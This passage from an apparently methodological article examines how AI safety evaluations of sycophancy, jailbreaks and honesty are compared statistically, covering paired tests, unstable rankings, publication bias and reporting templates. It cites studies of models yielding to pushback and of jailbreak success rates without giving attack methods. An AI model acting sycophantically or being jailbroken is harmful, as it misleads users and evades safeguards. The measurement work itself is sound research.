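Some of the error in these comparisons is bias from the order of the answers, not noise. In Anand's experiment, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when the judge saw its answer first, more than the median published gain of 7.0 points. Only 15.9% of the 227 papers in Anand's audit controlled for answer order, while 45.8% reported some measure of uncertainty.

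### Rankings that change with the settings

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested three open models on about 295 items from each of five benchmarks related to alignment, under as many as 48 combinations of prompt wording, randomness, number of worked examples and scoring method. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped order depending on the settings. On XSTest, different settings could produce all six possible rankings of the three models. On TruthfulQA, 48% of the settings disagreed with the majority about which model in one pair ranked higher.

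Two nearly tied models will change places easily, and *SafetyRepro* counts any difference between their scores, even a single item. Some reversals also come from comparing different measurements, one based on the model's written answer and the other on the probabilities of fixed answers. On TruthfulQA, the three models kept the same order in all 12 settings that used probabilities, but in 36% of the settings that used written answers, one pair was still in the opposite order from the majority.

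Differences between settings can also be much larger than sampling noise. Three popular software packages gave the same model TruthfulQA scores that differed by up to 21.7 points, because each package sets up the task differently. Clear differences between models may remain when the settings are fixed. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that the safest and least safe models kept their ranks across different prompts and scoring methods, but the ranks of fine-tuned models were unstable.

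### What two totals can show

Many studies publish two totals but no flips. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* points out that jailbreak papers typically don't show which prompts each version of an attack succeeded on. Repeating the experiment can also be difficult. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reviewed the code of 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of it ran without changes. But readers can still put limits on the paired p-value.

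Suppose a behavior occurs on B of N items in one condition and on A of the same items in the other. The gap between flips in the two directions must be |B − A|, but the number of flips can vary:

- The fewest possible flips is |B − A|, which happens if every flip goes the same way.
- The most possible flips is B + A or 2N − B − A, whichever is smaller. If both totals are low, the two sets of items with the behavior may not overlap at all, so each of those items flips. If both totals are high, the same can be true of the items without the behavior.

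Of F flips, (F + |B − A|)/2 go in the more common direction and the rest in the other. The p-value is lowest with the fewest possible flips and highest with the most. The difference is significant under any pairing if both of these p-values are below 0.05, and under no pairing if neither is. Otherwise, significance depends on the unreported number of flips, as it does for the rise in jailbreak success on Phi-4 that Pratap and colleagues reported.

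Readers can judge some differences without the two totals. A gap of four items or fewer is never significant with the mid-p test, which needs at least five flips. A gap of more than about 1.96 × √N items is always significant, because at most N items can flip.

| Items | Never significant | Always significant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points or less | 28 points or more |
| 100 | 4 points or less | 20 points or more |
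| 313 | 1.3 points or less | 11.2 points or more |
| 520 | 0.8 points or less | 8.7 points or more |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points or less | 6.2 points or more |

Kotawala's paper lists the flips for 16 pairs of models, so one can check how often the totals alone determine whether a difference is significant. Three differences are significant however the results are paired, and two are not significant under any pairing. The other 11 depend on the flips, and by the mid-p test four of them were significant and seven were not. The models being compared had similar scores, and totals are least informative in such cases.

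If an unpaired test finds a significant difference between two runs of the same items, a paired test would usually find one too. This assumes that the two runs are at least as alike as unrelated runs would be, which is almost always true. For unrelated runs, the paired and unpaired tests give nearly the same result.

### Twelve published comparisons

The next table applies the method to four studies each of sycophancy, jailbreaks and honesty. To qualify, a study had to be from 2025 or 2026, score items yes or no under two conditions, and report enough data to calculate the difference between conditions and the approximate number of items. For each topic, the table uses the first four qualifying studies in the order they appear in the earlier sections, and the first qualifying comparison from each study. Only three of the sycophancy studies in those sections qualified, so the fourth is one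 not discussed earlier. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models with and without agent software, using 200 items per model in each condition, and found a difference of 12.8 points.

The p-values are mid-p values, or the usual large-sample approximation for long lists.

| Topic | Comparison | Totals | p, fewest flips | p, most flips | Significant |
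|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Huang and Zhang: GPT-6 Astra with and without "Are you sure?" | 2 and 0 of 480 | 0.25 | 0.25 | under no pairing |
| Sycophancy | Fanous and colleagues: objection before or after the answer | 2,811 and 2,573 of 4,552 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | under any pairing |
| Sycophancy | Aamir and Bin Adil: two kinds of pushback, Qwen2.5 14B | about 66 and 64 of 339 | 0.25 | 0.86 | under no pairing |
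| Sycophancy | *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*: with and without agent software | 154 apart, of 1,200 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | under any pairing |
| Jailbreaks | *0%, 45%, or 99%*: with and without a decoy image | 28 and 52 of 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.007 | under any pairing |
| Jailbreaks | *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*: the same comparison | 41 and 56 of 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.13 | depends on flips |
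| Jailbreaks | Pratap and colleagues: Phi-4 with and without a defense | 38 and 24 of 100 | below 0.0001 | 0.08 | depends on flips |
| Jailbreaks | Nguyen and colleagues: two attacks on Vicuna | 32 and 16 of 50 | below 0.0001 | 0.02 | under any pairing |
| Honesty | *Before Agent Tells The Lie*: with and without steering | 358 and 250 of 500 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | under any pairing |
| Honesty | Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B with and without a weight edit | about 237 and 84 of 270 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | under any pairing |
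| Honesty | Góral and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B with and without steering | 380 and 208 of 1,000 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | under any pairing |
| Honesty | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*: two steering methods | 812 and 771 of 1,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.045 | under any pairing |

Eight of the 12 differences are significant under any pairing and two under none. For the other two, significance depends on the flips. These counts can't be used as a rate for the field because the studies are not a random sample, and researchers who publish enough detail to qualify may also run larger or more careful tests.

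The method also assumes that items are independent, which is doubtful for two of the eight. If the four responses to each question in the study by Fanous and colleagues always agreed, the highest possible p-value in their row would be 0.051 instead of 0.0001. In the study of agent software, the highest possible value would be 0.07 if all six models received the same 200 prompts and reacted to them alike. That study's published figures are also inconsistent. It reports a z-statistic of 5.72, but an ordinary two-group test of any two rates 12.8 points apart, with 1,200 responses in each condition, gives at least 6.2.

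The result in the last row is also fragile, because its highest p-value under the exact test is almost exactly 0.05 and the calculation assumes that the study used all 1,000 public examples of the MASK honesty test.

The two jailbreak results that depend on how many items flipped are probably significant. The decoy study reported a paired p-value of 0.006, and the two Phi-4 runs probably agree at least as often as unrelated runs would.

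Other comparisons from the same studies would make the table look less favorable. The weight edit beat activation steering by about 12 items out of 270, and the p-value could be as high as 0.17, depending on the missing flips. Whether the fall in honesty that Góral and colleagues found with an older steering method is significant also depends on the missing flips. It is much easier to show that an intervention is better than nothing than that it is better than a rival.

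A model with no significant difference in its row can also differ significantly on another measure. Aamir and Bin Adil's two rates were nearly equal, but the same model differed significantly in how often it committed to a wrong answer.

#### A rerun with no change

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) shows how much results can change from noise alone. It tried each of 100 harmful behaviors up to 100 times on four models, then repeated the experiment. The number of behaviors with at least one success changed little on three models (67 to 69, 22 to 23 and 22 to 22) but fell from 15 to 8 on Gemma.

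A defense added between those two runs would seem to have cut the number of vulnerable behaviors almost in half. The p-value for this drop could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.15, so it would count as a result that depends on the flips. Gemma's success rate per attempt was only about 0.2% in both runs. Most of its successes were probably isolated accidents, which would occur on different behaviors in each run.

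The study's bootstrap intervals did not solve this problem. In a simulation with a 1% success rate per attempt, they contained the true number of vulnerable behaviors in only 4% of datasets. Resampling can remove a behavior's only success, but it can't add a success to a behavior that had none, so the intervals are too low.

### Publication bias

A significant result is weaker evidence if researchers publish only their successes. Suppose researchers try 200 ways of reducing sycophancy, 20 of which work, and their tests have 50% power. On average, ten of the methods that work will show a significant improvement. So will four or five of the 180 that don't, because each has a 2.5% chance of showing one by luck. If only these results are published, nearly a third of the published methods don't work, even though every published method passes a test like the one in the table.

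It is unclear how strong this filter is in safety research. One could look for it by comparing the share of published results that are significant with the power of the tests behind them. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used sets to detect a fall in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%, and found that it ranged from 15% for the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59% for a 2,100-item version of SafetyBench. If nearly every published fall of that size on such sets is significant, many non-significant ones must have gone unpublished. Researchers can't make this comparison yet because too few studies publish the counts.

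Incentives also differ between kinds of study. Researchers proposing a new jailbreak benefit from a high attack success rate, while those proposing a defense benefit from a low one. A company that has just updated its model may prefer to find no difference. Pooling all three kinds of study could hide the bias in each, so a survey should look at them separately.

Selective publication mainly affects results close to the threshold. A method with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing better by at least 1.96 standard errors, but only about a one in 3.5 million chance of appearing better by at least five, so no plausible number of unpublished experiments could explain a difference that large.

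### Effects too large for sampling noise

Researchers can therefore answer much statistical criticism by pointing out that their main effects are far too large to be noise. The first three honesty rows in the table support this reply, as does Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's comparison of answer-selection rules on the 11,435 items of SafetyBench. Their method beat the other rules by 5 to 15 points for two Llama 2 models. Even the smallest gain, with 2,636 flips in its favor and 2,066 against, is more than eight standard errors from zero.

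*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) contains both large and borderline effects. On one measure, four sizes of Qwen3 differed between two conditions by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points, on about 1,635 prompts each. The smallest difference, about 85 prompts, would be significant even if the result had flipped on every prompt (p = 0.04). The published interval implies only about 220 flips, which puts the p-value below 0.0000001.

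On its main measure, five of six differences had p-values below 0.05, and four remained significant after a correction for six tests. The sixth had an exact p-value of 0.0535, although its bootstrap interval excluded zero.

Some safety studies are large. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared language models' responses through programming interfaces and ordinary chat windows, and its analysis included 18,984 matched pairs of responses. The researchers calculated in advance that detecting a difference between 50% and 57% would take 796 observations per condition. They note that this calculation assumed independent observations, which their design did not have, but the final sample was much larger than the calculation required.

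A difference too large to be sampling noise can still be attributed to the wrong cause. In *SafetyRepro*, switching between software packages changed one model's score by more than most of the interventions in the table did. Biased judges like those Arawjo simulated can also shift scores, and so can a difference between prompts like the one in SycEval.

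## What a report should state

Whether the rise in jailbreak success on Phi-4 is significant depends on the number of flips, which the researchers had but did not publish. Reporting rules could prevent omissions like this, but most existing rules are voluntary and few mention paired data.

### Rules and official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2, a voluntary US draft guideline released in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. Arawjo reports that this draft and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What Information Should AI Evaluators Share?* (2026) both call for confidence intervals. The Canadian text also calls for "error mitigation" when a language model acts as judge. Arawjo objects that such guidelines often leave the choice of method to the evaluator, even though many common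 methods work badly on small sets.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, with ten members including the US and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to use power analysis when judging whether a test has enough items, and to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. However, it excludes red-team testing, including automated refusal tests, and "propensity evaluations," which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. These exclusions cover most tests of sycophancy, refusals, jailbreaks and honesty, though the same statistics would apply to them.

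The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound under the test's own conditions), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Statistical power and significance are not among these requirements. A developer could hardly demonstrate internal validity while ignoring sampling noise, but the requirement as the network describes it doesn't specify a sample size or statistical test.

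NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has the rule with the most direct penalty, which is to reject papers submitted without a completed checklist. One checklist question is whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Authors may answer no if they explain why. They may also answer yes if they report a separate error bar for each of two runs, but those error bars don't show the flips between the runs. The rule does not apply to companies' own safety reports.

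### Three templates from researchers

Researchers have proposed more specific, non-binding templates. Kotawala has an eight-entry checklist for leaderboard comparisons, and Kaur has a 22-entry template for red-team tests that found no harmful answers. Huang and Zhang say a sycophancy flip rate should be reported with the kind of pushback, the answer format, the matched control, results for items near the model's own boundary and, where a right answer exists, the direction of the flips.

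| Entry | Kotawala | Kaur | Huang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | yes | yes | no |
| Flips in each direction | only through per-item data | no | direction, if a right answer exists |
| Confidence interval | for the number of items needed | upper bound on one rate | no |
| Runs per item | no | yes | no |
| Control condition | no | a model known to be harmful | the same conversation without pushback |
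| Judge error | no | no | no |
| Groups of related items | no | yes | no |
| Number of comparisons | yes | no | no |
| Minimum detectable change | yes | yes, fixed in advance | no |
| Per-item outcomes | yes | no | no |

Some of these gaps reflect each template's purpose. Kaur's template covers a single model's result, so there are no flips to report. Kotawala's template has no separate entry for flip counts, but anyone with the per-item outcomes can count them. Its lack of an interval for the difference itself is stranger. None of the three templates includes judge error, even though a language model or a program scores most safety tests.

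### A minimum report

The ten entries in the table let readers redo the main calculation and see which assumptions it depends on. The last column shows the entries for the invented sycophancy test with 50 items.

| Entry | Why readers need it | 50-item sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored in both runs (N) | Sets the precision and reveals dropped items | 50 |
| All four cells of the table | Allow any paired test or interval | 11 improved, 4 worsened, 9 sycophantic both times, 26 neither time |
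| Net change with a paired interval | Gives the size of the change and its uncertainty | 14-point reduction (95% Bonett-Price interval −1.6 to 28.6) |
| Test used, one- or two-sided | Tests disagree on borderline results | McNemar mid-p, two-sided, p = 0.077 |
| Runs per item | Repeated answers are not separate items | 1 per condition |
| Flip rate when nothing changes | Shows how many flips chance alone produces | **missing** |
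| Judge error under each condition | Unequal errors can imitate a change | **missing** |
| Groups of related items | Related items carry less information | **missing** |
| Number of comparisons made | More comparisons produce more false alarms | **missing** |
| Minimum detectable change, fixed in advance | Shows what a non-significant result could have missed | **missing** |

The entry for N should also include how many items the evaluator dropped and why. Huang and Zhang exclude invalid replies, but where the rate of these differed noticeably between pushback and control, they recalculated their main results for the restricted answer formats as if all the invalid replies had the same outcome, and no effect changed sign.

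A report should state all four cells of the paired table, because the two flip counts and N are enough to compute the test and the interval but not the two rates. With 11 items improved and 4 worsened out of 50, the sycophancy rate could have fallen from 22% to 8% or from 92% to 78%. A developer would probably release the model in the first case and keep working on it in the second.

The five missing entries could each change how a reader sees the 14-point reduction:

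- If the original model gave different results on 10 of the 50 items when run twice, chance variation could account for most of the 15 flips. In a pushback test, a matched control takes the place of this rerun.
- If the judge missed three sycophantic answers only because the retrained model agrees more politely, the real reduction was 8 points.
- If the 50 prompts came from ten templates, and changes within a template had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about −4 to 31 points.
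- If sycophancy was one of five unrelated behaviors that the developer tested, there was about a one in three chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.077 without any real change.
- Before the test, the developer could have assumed a flip rate between 20% and 40% and written down a minimum detectable change of 17 to 24 points. The figure of 21 points calculated earlier uses the observed flip rate, so it doesn't count as fixed in advance.

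### Preregistration

Preregistering a test means publishing or depositing a dated plan for the analysis before seeing the results. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling method and their decision criteria. For the sycophancy test, a plan that named the test would have ruled out switching later to a one-sided version.

A correction for multiple tests can't replace choosing the tests in advance. Huang and Zhang note that Holm's correction covers the nine main tests they chose after a first look at the data, "but not their selection." They excluded GPT-6 Astra from their cross-model comparisons because they added it after choosing those tests.

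A developer that wants to keep its plan private can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the plan. Publishing either the plan or its hash doesn't stop a developer from running the test privately, looking at the result and then registering a plan. Preregistration is therefore most convincing when an outside body holds the test items until the plan is registered.

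### Releasing per-item outcomes

Per-item outcomes let readers count the flips, try another test, or compare two models that different teams ran on the same items. The file can be a simple table. Chandrahas uses one row per answer, with columns for the item, model and score, and optional columns for the category and run. A safety release would also need the template each item came from and any human labels.

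Without such a file, readers can miss differences that a paired test would detect. In a case study, Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test to compare nine models' published accuracy on the 14,042 questions of the knowledge test MMLU, because the results for individual questions were not public. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. A paired test would find all three significant if the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.3, the low end of the range that Anthropic reported for frontier models.

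Other researchers can also reuse released outcomes. Arawjo could check confidence intervals on real data because the OpenEval dataset contains item-level results, and Kotawala's leaderboard audit relied on published scores for each question.

### Objections

#### The items must stay secret

Published items can end up in training data, and a list of harmful prompts that work would help attackers. The International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce the first risk. But none of the ten entries reveals an item, and a developer can release outcomes under anonymous item numbers, as long as each item keeps the same number in every run. An evaluator can also keep items secret and still report uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a government program that tests models on data their developers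 have not seen. Under NIST's (2026) rules for the program, the public results include measures of uncertainty.

Using anonymous numbers resolves only part of the objection, because only someone with access to the items can judge whether the prompts are realistic and the scores correct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors who see confidential material, with a redacted report for the public and a full one for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. If the items leak later, the released outcomes would also show which prompts had succeeded.

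#### Extra runs cost money

Kaur argues that filling in a template mostly means reporting data that laboratories already hold. That is true of the counts, the test and the number of comparisons, but the rerun and the judge check need new work, though not much for a chat model. For the sycophancy test, rerunning the original model would add 50 responses to the 100 the developer already has. Labeling 30 items, the number Arawjo recommends, under both conditions would take 60 human judgments.

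Rerunning an evaluation costs much more when an agent works for hours on each task or an attack needs thousands of model calls per request. The evaluator could then rerun a random sample of the items, but the estimate would be rough. If 2 of 20 items flipped, the true flip rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. An evaluator who can't afford the rerun can still report the flip rate as "not measured," so readers know what they are taking on trust.

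#### Thresholds invite mechanical verdicts

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise," and the NeurIPS question about error bars shows how easily an author can tick a box. The minimum report has no pass mark, so evaluators have less to game. A developer could still enter whatever minimum detectable change the budget allowed, and that entry is useful only if the developer also explains why a change of that size would matter.

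Kaur instead makes the verdict more mechanical. The template requires evaluators to choose, from a fixed list, the strongest claim their test supports. If a test produces no harmful answers to 520 prompts, evaluators can claim a tenfold shift in the odds toward safety when the assumed harm rate is 1%, but only an upper bound on the actual rate when the assumed rate is 0.01%. This prevents vague assurances, but the permitted claim depends heavily on a harm rate that someone has to assume.

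#### Validity matters more than precision

A narrow interval is little help if the test measures the wrong thing. Readers could not have learned from full flip counts that SycEval's two kinds of objection differed in whether they named an answer. The International Network warns that automated scoring can steer evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily. Kotawala accepts that a benchmark can be large enough to resolve a difference and still fail to measure what it is supposed to.

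This objection is right about priorities. An evaluator with a week to spare should usually build a better control before writing 500 more prompts. But the objection is a weak reason to leave out the ten entries, since most take minutes to fill in, and reading the flips can also help check validity. In the sycophancy test, the whole net change comes from 15 items, so one person could read all 30 answers in an afternoon and might well notice if the judge scores politeness as honesty. Reading the flips will not reveal a fault that affects both runs equally, such as prompts unlike anything real users write.

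### Software

Several free Python packages do most of the calculations.

| Package | Paired tests and intervals | Other functions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *evalstats* (Arawjo) | Mid-p McNemar, Bonett-Price | Multiple comparisons, judge correction | At least 15 items, or 50 with judge correction, which excludes repeated runs |
| *evalci* (Chandrahas) | Exact or continuity-corrected McNemar, permutation test, bootstrap | Multiple comparisons, clusters, power | No judge correction; bootstrap intervals are often too narrow on small sets |
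| *llm-power* (Kotawala) | Paired bootstrap | Number of items needed, including from flip counts | One function gives about half the correct number |
| *statsmodels* | Exact and asymptotic McNemar | Multiple comparisons, two-group power | General-purpose, with no format for evaluation data |
| *ppi_py* | None | Judge-corrected means and regressions | No paired tests |

The faulty figure in *llm-power* comes from its "proportions" function, which applies the shortcut Kotawala warns against. Its "paired binary" function gives the right number. *evalci* can read results directly from two widely used evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. An evaluator who needs both judge correction and an adjustment for shared templates will probably have to combine packages.

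For tests with many items and repeated runs, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that also estimates each item's difficulty and how much variance comes from each source. Most general statistics programs can fit them.

A spreadsheet is enough for a small test. When 4 of 15 flips are in the less common direction, `=2*BINOM.DIST(4,15,0.5,TRUE)` gives the exact p-value of 0.118. Subtracting `BINOM.DIST(4,15,0.5,FALSE)` from that result gives the mid-p value of 0.077.
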